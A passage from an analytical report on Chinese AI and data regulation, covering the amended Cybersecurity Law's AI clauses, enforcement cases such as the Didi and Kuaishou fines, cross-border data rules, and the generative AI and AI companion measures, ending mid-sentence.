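Lawyers differ on who can face the maximum fine of 10 million yuan. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) applies it only to critical infrastructure operators and gives a limit of 2 million for everyone else. The law's text supports a wider reading. The highest band of fines in Article 61 covers the failures in both preceding paragraphs, and the first of those applies to ordinary operators. The article mentions the collapse of critical infrastructure only as an example of sufficiently severe damage. Article 69, on prohibited content,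 also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for any operator, without mentioning infrastructure.

### The fines came first

The CAC's first draft of the amendment, published in September 2022, was harsher than the text that passed. In a commentary for the Han Kun law firm, Duan, Cai and Jin (2022) reported that the draft would allow fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, and would let regulators bar responsible managers from their posts. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, 5 per cent would be 500 million, fifty times the limit the legislature eventually adopted.

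Articles 3 and 20 were late additions. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported that the draft lawmakers first considered in September 2025 had no AI content. Both articles appear in a report by the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee dated 24 October, four days before the vote. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the report. Some members had asked for the law to reflect Xi's thinking on making China a "cyber power", so the committee proposed Article 3, which includes the coordinating version of the formulation. Members, local governments and the public had also asked for a response to the rapid development of AI, so the committee proposed Article 20.

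The wording of the phrase therefore played no part in the penalties, which officials had been drafting for three years. The phrase could have influenced them earlier as party policy, which it had been since 2020. But the proposed maximum fell while party policy stayed the same, which fits better with Singer and Sheehan's account of a looser period after 2022. A less political explanation is that the Personal Information Protection Law already had the higher maximum, and drafters may have decided that one such law was enough.

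Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote in *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper, that the higher fines were one expression of equal emphasis on development and security. But the 2022 draft, which had a maximum many times higher for large companies, would have fitted that description just as well. So a company can't tell from the phrase whether to expect a maximum fine of 10 million yuan or 5 per cent of its turnover.

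### Article 20, phrase by phrase

Article 20 has two paragraphs, both with "the state" as their subject. The state first commits to supporting basic theoretical research in AI and the development of "key technologies such as algorithms". It will also build up infrastructure, such as training data and computing power. These are promises of help to developers, with no amounts, deadlines or conditions.

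The next two commitments concern safeguards. The state will improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". *Anquan* (安全) can again mean either "security" or "safety", and Geopolitechs translates the last two words as "safety supervision". Neither translation specifies which risks to monitor, who should monitor them, or what happens when an assessment finds something dangerous. The paragraph then returns to growth, ending with a commitment to promote the "application and healthy development" of AI.

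The wording changed slightly in the last four days before adoption. The committee's report had proposed to "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision" and to promote healthy development. The adopted text drops "innovate", puts supervision in the same phrase as risk assessment, and adds "application" to the closing aim. This puts slightly more emphasis on spreading the use of AI, which the government was also promoting through its AI Plus programme. The changes are small and neither version imposes a duty, so little can be concluded from them.

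Most of the second paragraph of Article 20 comes from Article 18 of the 2016 law, which supported new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of "new network technologies" to improve protection. The amendment moved that sentence and added AI to it. The paragraph is about using AI to defend networks and adds nothing about the dangers of AI systems themselves.

Article 20's position in the law marks it as a principle clause. It is in Chapter II, on support and promotion, among articles on training and public education. The duties in the following chapters begin with words such as "network operators shall", and the penalty articles list the duties they enforce. None of the penalty articles lists Article 3 or Article 20. Article 20 imposes no duties on developers, so a developer could not violate it even by ignoring every risk in its models.

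AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, also concluded soon after the vote that the clause signals policy but creates no binding obligations and addresses no specific risk, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Official accounts made the clause sound more important. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) described a framework for AI safety and quoted Hao Ping, a member of the standing committee, who wanted a legal framework to make AI technologies comply with security standards. The adopted article does not name any security standards or require compliance with them.

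Article 20 gets the lowest score on the scale of attention to frontier risks because it mentions *anquan* and risk only in general terms. Article 29 (formerly 27), which dates from 2016, does bear on one frontier harm. It bans hacking and the supply of programs "specifically used" for it, whether or not AI is involved. That wording would probably not cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at finding security holes. The law does not address biological weapons or loss of control.

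### What a principle clause can and cannot do

Regulators can't fine anyone under Article 20, but it may serve as a foundation for later rules. The law firm Covington said on its blog, Inside Privacy, that it expected the article to develop this way, and Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global, called it a legal basis for future rules on AI safety.

The law's general clause on incident reporting has since become a precise duty. Article 27 requires operators to report cybersecurity incidents "in accordance with regulations", and Article 61 sets the fine for failing to do so. The CAC specified the details in September 2025. Inside Privacy reports that operators must now notify the authorities within four hours of discovering a serious incident, such as a leak affecting a million people. Unlike Article 27, Article 20 contains no instruction to follow regulations and carries no penalty,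 so a ministry relying on it would have to find penalties in another provision.

The CAC was able to issue its rules on deepfakes and generative AI before the law mentioned AI, so a new legal basis would matter most for activities that those rules leave out. According to a *Science* article by Chinese scholars and company researchers, as summarised by AI Safety in China, current regulation concentrates on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. A requirement to test powerful models before release for their ability to help with bioweapons would go beyond current regulation. Its drafters could plausibly cite the words "risk monitoring and assessment", but no such requirement has yet appeared.

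Principle clauses can also influence judges. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that adopts the equal-emphasis version of the formulation as a principle. According to Zou, courts will generally hold someone liable for harm done by AI only if that person was at fault, taking account of how autonomous and transparent the system was. A provider of generative AI that fails to act after a victim's complaint must pay for the damage. Zou presents the guidance and Article 20 as parts of one approach. However, the court's wording is closer to the 2023 generative AI rules than to the new Article 3, so the amendment may have had little influence on the guidance.

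Finally, Article 20 allows different readings, much as Zeng would predict. In Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English translation of part of Zou's article, Zou says that the law treats AI neither as a mere source of risk nor as "a privileged sphere exempt from regulation". Two of his university colleagues stressed different things when the amendment took effect. Zhao Peng told the news site Huanqiu that it reflected the coordinating version, encouraging innovation while protecting the rights of people it affects. Zhang Linghan, who had argued in 2023 that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security, said in another Huanqiu report that the new clause fully supported AI development.

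### Enforcement in 2026

The largest penalty of the year under the law was unrelated to AI. On the night of 22 December 2025, pornographic videos appeared in livestreams on Kuaishou, one of China's biggest short-video apps, and the company shut down its livestreaming section. Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) reported that Beijing's cyberspace regulator fined the company 119.1 million yuan on 6 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* lists the violations as failures to protect the network, repair its vulnerabilities and remove illegal content. The 2016 law already contained all three duties.

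The sum is almost twelve times the highest fixed fine in the amended law. The incident happened before the amendment took effect, when the maximum for leaving prohibited content online was 500,000 yuan. The regulator also cited the Administrative Penalty Law and may have counted many violations separately. MLex's *China's record fine against Kuaishou raises questions over discretionary power* (2026) reported doubts about the regulator's use of its discretion. The case is a reason not to judge strictness by the law's maximum fines, at least where political or moral content is involved.

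Most cases have milder outcomes. Throughout 2025 the CAC and its local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). In January 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office published eight model cases on data protection, two of which ended in fines.

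Regulators have been busy with AI too, using other legal instruments. On 15 September the CAC published ten typical cases. It cited the Cybersecurity Law in five of them, all conventional security failures. One was a hospital whose systems still had 700 vulnerabilities after the regulator had ordered a full repair. The two AI cases rested on rules about deepfakes, generative AI, content labels and security assessments:

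- A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation without labelling the output or completing a security assessment. The regulator had its mini-program taken offline.
- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the fault.

Six of the other eight cases ended in fines, but neither of these did.

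The wider campaign against AI misuse focused mostly on content. It targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

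The police relied on even older laws. In November the Ministry of Public Security publicised ten cases of people who had used AI tools to deceive the public, including a man who faked a video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing. Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) reprints the ministry's legal explanation, which cites the public-order law and the criminal law. Both punish spreading false alarms, regardless of the tool used.

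None of these penalties was based on Article 20, and no other publicly reported fine appears to have been. No rules seem to be based on it either. In July 2026 the CAC published draft measures on internet information services, revised partly to match the amended law. The draft cites the Cybersecurity Law as its legal basis without naming any article. Its statement of principles lists party leadership and socialist values first, then "innovative development", and omits the wording on coordinating development and security that the legislature had added to the law nine months earlier.

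## Data rules: the Data Security Law, the Didi penalty and the 2024 relaxation

The Data Security Law is a clearer test of the formulation than the Cybersecurity Law because it called for coordinating development and security from the start. The legislature passed it on 10 June 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies. NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of its passage, still lists the 2021 text as current. Under that text, in 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan and put strict controls on sending data abroad. Less than two years later, it exempted many companies from those controls.

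### Article 13 and the duties that follow it

Article 13 opens a chapter titled "Data Security and Development". In DigiChina's translation, it commits the state "to coordinate overall development and security". Under the article, growth in the data industry should promote data security, which should in turn protect that growth. Like the phrase itself, the article has no rule for when the two goals conflict.

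The seven articles after Article 13 promote development. They require provincial governments to include the digital economy in their development plans and commit the state to building a market for trading data. The law sets no penalties for violating these articles or Article 13, so Article 13 is a statement of principle.

The Data Security Law's enforceable duties come in its later chapters. Article 21 requires officials to grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it would cause. Ministries and regions write catalogues of "important data". Stricter rules apply to "core" data, which relates to national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Companies that handle important data must name the people responsible for its security, assess the risks periodically and send the results to the authorities.

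Article 24 of the Data Security Law creates a national security review for any handling of data that affects, or might affect, national security. Unlike the Cybersecurity Law's review of network purchases, this one can apply to any company. Its decisions are final.

The Data Security Law limits data exports in three articles. Article 25 allows export controls on certain categories of data. Article 31 keeps the Cybersecurity Law's export rules for critical infrastructure operators and requires the CAC and other departments to write rules for other exporters of important data. Article 36 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

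The fines are moderate by comparison. A company that neglects its general security duties can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the fault or causes a serious leak. The highest fine in the law is 10 million yuan, for endangering national security by breaking the rules on core data.

The law scores at the bottom of the scale for attention to frontier risks. It covers harm from the loss or misuse of data, but not harm from an AI model trained on that data. Article 28 comes closest. It requires research on new data technologies to benefit society and respect ethics, but it carries no penalty. Ministries could probably list datasets on dangerous pathogens as important data, because the CAC's definition of the term includes harm to public health. That would restrict the export of these datasets but not their use by Chinese developers.

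### The Didi penalty

Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cybersecurity Review Office, a body the CAC had set up, announced a security review of its ride-hailing app. DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), a collection of expert comments on the case, mentions that regulators had reportedly warned Didi about the listing beforehand.

The Data Security Law would not take effect until September, so the office based its review on the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. After the review, the CAC opened a formal investigation, questioned Didi, collected technical evidence and heard the company's defence. The Personal Information Protection Law came into force in November 2021, while the case was still running. Didi's share price fell steeply, and the company withdrew from the New York exchange.

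On 21 July 2022 the CAC announced fines of 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for Didi and 1 million yuan each for its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Liu Qing. The CAC listed 16 violations in accompanying answers to journalists, which DigiChina translated with the decision. Didi had illegally collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones and gathered facial recognition data on passengers 107 million times. It had also stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. In all, the CAC counted 64.7 billion items of personal information that Didi had handled illegally since June 2015.

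The decision cites four laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on administrative penalties. The fine was about 800 times the maximum in the Data Security Law, so most of it probably rests on the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's turnover in the previous year. A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022), put the penalty at more than 4 per cent of Didi's annual revenue. The Personal Information Protection Law came into force four months after the review began, but the CAC noted that the violations had continued under each new law. According to 張, 志賀 and 郭 (2022), lawyers at the Japanese firm Nishimura & Asahi, this was the first penalty under that law against an entity outside China, because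 the penalised company was registered in the Cayman Islands.

The CAC said that Didi had handled data in ways that seriously affected national security and had only pretended to comply with regulators' demands, but it has not published the details, citing national security. It called the penalty "special and different from regular administrative punishment". The published violations concern privacy, although the case was reportedly triggered by Didi's listing abroad. Another company with the same privacy failings could not predict its own fine from the decision.

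The official answers are almost entirely about security. Development appears only in the last sentence, where the CAC promises that enforcement will advance the "healthy, regulated, and orderly development" of internet companies. The CAC did not quote the coordinating version of the formulation, even though one of the laws it was enforcing contains it.

China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches* (2022) reported that many experts thought the fine meant the data crackdown was about to end, and that the slowing economy was pushing Beijing towards more predictable rules. The experts were eventually right, but strict new rules on data exports took effect only six weeks after the fine.

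### Sending data abroad in 2022 and in 2024

The CAC issued its measures on security assessments for data exports on 7 July 2022, two weeks before the Didi decision, and they took effect on 1 September. According to DigiChina's translation, a company that met any of several conditions had to assess the risks itself, draw up a contract with the foreign recipient and apply to the CAC through its provincial office. The authorities had up to 12 working days to check and accept the application and another 45 to decide it, with more time for complicated cases. Companies already sending data abroad had six months to comply. In its published answers about the measures, the CAC counted data stored on a server in China as exported if someone abroad could open it.

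Companies below the thresholds had two lighter options for personal information. They could sign a standard contract written by the CAC or obtain a certificate from an approved body.

On 22 March 2024 the CAC published the Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows, which took effect immediately. The table compares their conditions with those in the earlier rules.

| Data sent abroad | 2022 measures | 2024 provisions |
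|---|---|---|
| Important data | Security assessment | Security assessment, but only once the authorities have notified the company or announced publicly that the data is important |
| Personal information, sent by a critical infrastructure operator | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Personal information, sent by any company that handles data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment, however small the transfer | No special rule |
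| Ordinary personal information, sent by other companies | Security assessment above 100,000 people, counted from 1 January of the previous year | Counted from 1 January of the current year: assessment from 1 million people; contract or certificate from 100,000; no procedure below that |
| Sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data | Security assessment above 10,000 people, counted from 1 January of the previous year | Assessment from 10,000 people, counted from 1 January of the current year; contract or certificate below that |
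| Validity of an approved assessment | 2 years | 3 years, with a possible extension of 3 more |

The 2024 provisions also exempted some transfers of any size from all three procedures. These include transfers of personal information that a company must send abroad to book a customer's flight or hotel, deliver a parcel or make a payment, and of employee data that a multinational needs to manage staff. Exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds.

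A hypothetical clothing chain has 1.2 million members in its Chinese loyalty scheme. Each year it sends the names, email addresses and purchase records of 60,000 of them to a marketing office in Singapore. The chain does not run critical infrastructure, and the data is neither important nor sensitive under Chinese law. The 2022 measures would have required a security assessment because the chain handles data on more than 1 million people, even though it exports data on only 60,000. Under the 2024 provisions it needs no assessment, contract or certificate, because it exports data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. It must still inform its members, obtain their consent and assess the effect on their privacy.

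The 2024 rules also shortened the counting period. Suppose the chain had 400,000 members and sent the records of a different 60,000 each year. Under the 2022 measures, its total would have reached 120,000 by the end of the second year and triggered an assessment. The 2024 count restarts every January, so the chain would never reach 100,000.

### How officials explained the two sets of rules

In July 2022 the CAC said that sending data abroad affects individuals' rights, national security and the public interest. Its stated aims were to regulate exports, protect personal information, safeguard national security and promote the "secure and free" flow of data across borders. In its 2024 explanation, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024), the CAC put convenience first. It said it was relaxing the conditions for exports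 and narrowing the scope of assessments "while ensuring national data security". It hoped to cut companies' compliance costs, release the value of data and support the "high-quality development of the digital economy".

In both explanations, the stated aim is therefore to serve security and the flow of data together, but neither uses the "coordinating" version of the formulation. Scholars have since used it. Xu and Zuo (2025), in *China's Approach to Cross-Border Data Flow Governance in the Context of Global Competition*, call "coordinating security and development" the policy goal of the whole regime and treat its successive revisions as improvements to a single model. They put security first, reversing the party's usual order; scholars are less careful with formulations than party organs are.

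Commercial pressure explains the relaxation better. Geopolitechs attributes the revision to persistent complaints from foreign companies that the rules were strict and vague, complaints from private Chinese companies, and a difficult economy. The CAC approved the text in November 2023 but did not release it until the eve of the China Development Forum, where senior officials meet foreign chief executives. CMS's *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions*, a law firm's summary, likewise cites compliance costs and China's wish to attract foreign investment.

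The final provisions were looser than the September 2023 draft on personal information but tighter in two other respects. The CAC added a duty for companies to identify and declare important data themselves, and it limited the freedom of free trade zones to set their own rules. Geopolitechs reads these additions as a compromise between officials who put national security first and officials who put development first. This reading is inferred from the changes in the text, since the officials' arguments are not public, but it fits Zeng's view that different groups interpret a shared phrase according to their own priorities. Geopolitechs also warns against seeing political intent everywhere, and thinks much of the earlier strictness came from regulators who had not yet worked out the technical details.

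### The National Data Administration and the rules since 2024

In 2023 China created a separate agency for the economic use of data, the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, the economic planning agency. The CAC kept its authority over data security. The 2024 rules on data exports, available in English as Hao's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), gave the new agency a small role. Free trade zones may write "negative lists" of the data that still needs an assessment, contract or certificate, and companies in the zone may export all other data without these. The zones must file the lists with both the CAC and the National Data Administration.

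Shanghai published its first list in February 2025. The city's cyberspace office began its answers to journalists with safeguarding national data security and ended by celebrating a step towards greater opening and high-quality development. According to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026), the city expanded the list in May 2026, which made compliance easier for foreign companies. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* reports that, according to the CAC, such lists have eased exports in 17 fields, including cars, pharmaceuticals and civil aviation.

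Within China, the National Data Administration promotes data as an economic resource. An article in the *People's Daily* in June 2026 described data as a basic national strategic resource and a new factor of production, alongside land and labour. The agency reported that China had more than 100,000 high-quality datasets by the end of 2025. Its head, Liu Liehong, told a conference in July 2026 that the agency would speed up national standards for their format, quality and labelling, according to National Business Daily, a financial newspaper.

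Liu met cybersecurity companies and research institutes the same month, under the slogan of securing the "bottom line" while speeding up the use of data. The agency promised to use "high-level security to guarantee high-quality development", according to the financial news outlet Yicai. The phrase is close to the second half of Article 13, and the agency was using it to recruit security companies to help exploit data. On 26 November the agency published draft guidance on data for AI. Xinhua describes twelve measures, including applying property rights in data to AI, encouraging companies to pay for the data they use and clarifying who is liable when data changes hands.

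The CAC and its local offices tightened enforcement over the same months. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) describes campaigns aimed at particular industries. In July the Shanghai office disclosed a fine of 10 million yuan against the local branch of the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required assessment. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine yet for breaking the export rules. The 2024 provisions exempt data needed to book flights and hotels, so China Briefing infers that Ctrip exported more than its bookings required. In August the authorities proposed that companies handling personal information on a large scale register and set up an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026).

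Regulation in 2026 was therefore becoming looser in some ways and stricter in others. Officials eased the conditions for exporting data and pushed companies to use more data within China, while increasing the penalties for breaking the remaining rules. A single score for strictness would hide these differences. Article 13 is compatible with all of these changes.

### What a reader of Article 13 could have predicted

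No one reading Article 13 in June 2021 could have known that the threshold for exporting ordinary personal information would be 100,000 people in 2022 and 1 million in 2024. The phrase was just as uninformative after the export rules loosened. Article 3 of the State Council's detailed regulations on network data, issued later in 2024, repeated the promise to coordinate the use of data with its security.

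Other wording in the rules did change along with their content. Geopolitechs points out that the CAC moved "promoting" ahead of "regulating" in the title of the 2024 provisions between the draft and the final version. But the new title appeared on the same day as the new thresholds, so it could not have warned anyone. Published drafts gave more notice. The CAC released a draft of the assessment measures in October 2021 and a draft of the relaxation in September 2023, each about half a year or more before the final text.

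The legal categories were the best predictor of which controls would last. Critical infrastructure operators and exporters of important data faced an assessment under both sets of rules, while the CAC loosened the rules for ordinary personal information held by ordinary companies. The CAC explained in 2024 that "important data" means data important to the nation, not to a company or an individual. A company planning to export data would learn more by checking whether its ministry had listed that data in a catalogue than by reading the law's statement of principles.

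The sequence also fits economic conditions, but only with a delay. The CAC drafted the strict export rules in 2021, when growth was strong, and issued them in 2022, when it had slowed sharply. Under Singer and Sheehan's account, the CAC should have retreated that year, but the retreat came only in the draft of September 2023. This suggests that a rule reflects economic conditions when officials begin writing it more than conditions when it takes effect, though with only one tightening and one loosening, the pattern could be a coincidence. The fines fit less well, since the CAC imposed its enormous penalty on Didi in a weak year for the economy.

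## Rules on generative AI and AI companions: draft against final text

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and on AI companions in December 2025, took comments on each, and issued noticeably different final texts a few months later. Neither draft contained the equal-emphasis version of the formulation. The 2023 final text contains it, and the 2026 one almost certainly does. Both final texts are easier on most companies than the drafts were, but the two revisions changed fines in opposite directions, and the companion rules became stricter on services for children.

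### Generative AI, April to July 2023

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) give the April draft in Chinese and English in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 3 committed the state to supporting home-grown innovation in basic AI technologies, their wide application and international cooperation. Its only reference to security was a preference for "secure and reliable" software, computing and data. The duties that followed were as strict as those of the crackdown, although this principle clause suggested a lenient rule.

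The final text is dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The new Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
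|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Offering generative AI services to the public; an exemption for research, development and use that does not reach the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve it on the same four points |
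| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model (no deadline) and report to the authorities |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Excessive reliance or addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warning, order to correct, suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, order to correct, suspension |

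The final text changed the rules on accuracy and training data to require effort from providers instead of a result. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for the founding of a dynasty, its provider would have broken the draft rule and had three months to train the error out of the model. Under the final text, the provider complies if it can show that it is working to improve accuracy in a way that suits its service.

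*China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mark, 2023) describes the final version as more supportive in tone than the draft. PwC's August 2023 briefing took the deletion of the fine as a sign that regulators now preferred to guide companies towards correcting faults before punishing them.

The research exemption in the final text may have changed less than it seems to. In the English translation, the draft covers research and development even when no service is offered to the public. The Chinese sentence (研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的) can also mean that the draft covered developers only when they served the public. On that reading, the exemption clarified the scope of the rules but didn't remove any duty.

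The exemption matters for frontier AI safety because a company can train a very capable model, test it and use it internally without coming under the measures. Some of the most serious risks, such as theft of the model or loss of control during testing, could arise at that stage. The draft had listed writing malicious software among the abuses for which a provider must suspend or cut off a user. The final text refers only to "illegal activities", which still covers writing malware to attack others, but the revision removed the only named harm that came close to a frontier risk.

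The CAC did not loosen political control. Both texts require content to respect the "core socialist values" and ban incitement against the state. The final text added a duty to report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities. It also let the CAC arrange technical measures, in practice blocking, against foreign services that break Chinese rules. According to the scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang, the rules particularly target risks to information content. This pattern fits the narrower version of the view that the "development and security" formulation is cover for industry.

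The equal-emphasis wording was already official language in April 2023, but the CAC left it out of the draft, which it published alone. The phrase entered the text when the NDRC and other bodies became co-issuers, so it may reflect the influence of officials whose job is to promote growth, as Zeng's account would predict. The timing also suggests that the CAC retreated quickly. According to the official Chinese text, a CAC leadership meeting approved the measures on 23 May, six weeks after the draft came out. The ministries could still have changed the text before July, so the date doesn't prove that the CAC had already accepted the milder version.

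### Filing and the tests behind it

Filing gives the measures most of their practical force. The final text requires it of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes public chatbots. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The provider tests its training data and its model against the generative AI safety standard and writes up a safety assessment.
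2. It submits the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, together with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the material, tries out the model and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office.

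Providers must also file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Filing works more like licensing than notification, because a provider that fails the tests can't lawfully launch. The CAC's list had 346 services by the end of March 2025.

TC260 set the first pass marks in a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The national standard grew out of this document. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that the version the government issued in April 2025 has detailed numerical benchmarks too, and that it kept most core provisions of the previous year's draft. These are the marks in the 2024 document:

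| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

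The last two tests come closer than any principle clause to defining how much usefulness developers should give up for security. A model that refuses everything could pass the first refusal test but would fail the second. The limit on refusals has a political purpose as well as a commercial one. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and regulators want chatbots to give approved answers instead of changing the subject.

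A 90 per cent pass mark also shows that the drafters had in mind harms that are limited in each instance. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That tolerance may be sensible for rude or biased remarks, but it would make no sense for instructions on spreading a pathogen, where a single usable answer could cause serious harm.

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of the core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular fields. Most concern content, and all concern harms that models can already cause. The 2024 technical document also mentioned frontier risks: that a model might deceive people, copy itself, or help create malware or biological or chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the drafters removed this reference from the draft national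 standard, and it did not return in the final version.

The draft standard therefore named specific frontier risks and the final text names none, while the party's wording on development and security stayed the same. The newsletter gives no reason for the removal. Perhaps TC260 saw no way to test for self-replication with a question bank, or thought the subject belonged in its non-binding safety framework, which appeared a few months after the draft standard. A provider can complete its filing without testing for any of these dangers.

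The standard and two companion standards on data took effect in November 2025. The final versions are stricter than the drafts in some places and looser in others. Providers must now test in several languages if the service supports them, and models that run on a user's device must meet equivalent moderation standards. One of the data standards covers examples that human annotators write or grade to train a model. Its draft required 30 per cent of these examples to be about safety, but the final version requires 3 per cent, with at least 200 for each risk.

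### AI companions, December 2025 to April 2026

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a relative. The CAC published draft rules restricting them on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates the draft and summarises an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi, a researcher at a government think tank. Li cited lawsuits in the United States alleging that Character.AI had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers. He also pointed out that the AI Plus programme of the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for faster development of companion AI.

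Five agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. Jiang (2026) reported for China Daily that the regulator would seek "a balance between development and security" (*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

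| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Principle clause (Article 3) | Combine healthy development with governance by law; prevent abuse and loss of control | Pair development with security; combine innovation with governance by law |
| Services covered | Human-like services that interact emotionally with users | Only continuous emotional interaction; exemptions for customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research |
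| User says they will harm themselves | A person takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of this data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Older users | Ban on imitating their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and help on request |
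| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Ban on virtual partners and relatives; guardian's consent for other companion services under the age of 14 |
| Major safety risks | Restrict or suspend the service, keep records and report to the authorities | Restrict or suspend the service and keep records |
| Fines where no other law sets one | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 if a violation harms users' life or health |

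The new Article 3 almost certainly contains the equal-emphasis version. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa uses a phrase meaning to make development and security compatible, and the rest of the sentence matches Article 3 of the 2023 measures.

The drafters also dropped the words 防止滥用失控, which Geopolitechs translates as "prevents abuse and loss of control". In a rule about companion apps, 失控 more likely meant that use of the apps might get out of hand. Chinese writers also use the word for losing control of an AI system, but the deletion was probably not a retreat on frontier risks. The Chinese text shows that none of the draft's duties depended on the word.

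Most of the softening followed from the burden the draft would have placed on developers. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, had called the consent rule for training data a prime candidate for weakening. Nearly all Chinese developers train their models on users' conversations by default and let people opt out, so an opt-in rule would have cut off most of that data. They also doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, although the draft's definition was wide enough to allow it. The final text weakened the consent rule and did not impose such heavy duties on every chatbot.

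Singer and Sheehan also called the human takeover rule "logistically complicated", and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger's sudden appearance in a private conversation could make a crisis worse. They based these February forecasts on what each duty would cost companies. They could not have used the equal-emphasis wording of Article 3, which did not appear until April.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the consent rule remains in the final text. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Han Kun law firm, advise that companies may still have to change their opt-out systems. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits the duty to sensitive personal information, as the final text does. The difference may be small in practice, because people tell AI companions about their health and sex lives, and a company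 would need a reliable way to separate those passages from the rest before training on them.

Where the rules begin to apply is also unsettled, because the final text does not define "continuous" emotional interaction. While the draft was open for comment, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, proposed a test with three criteria:

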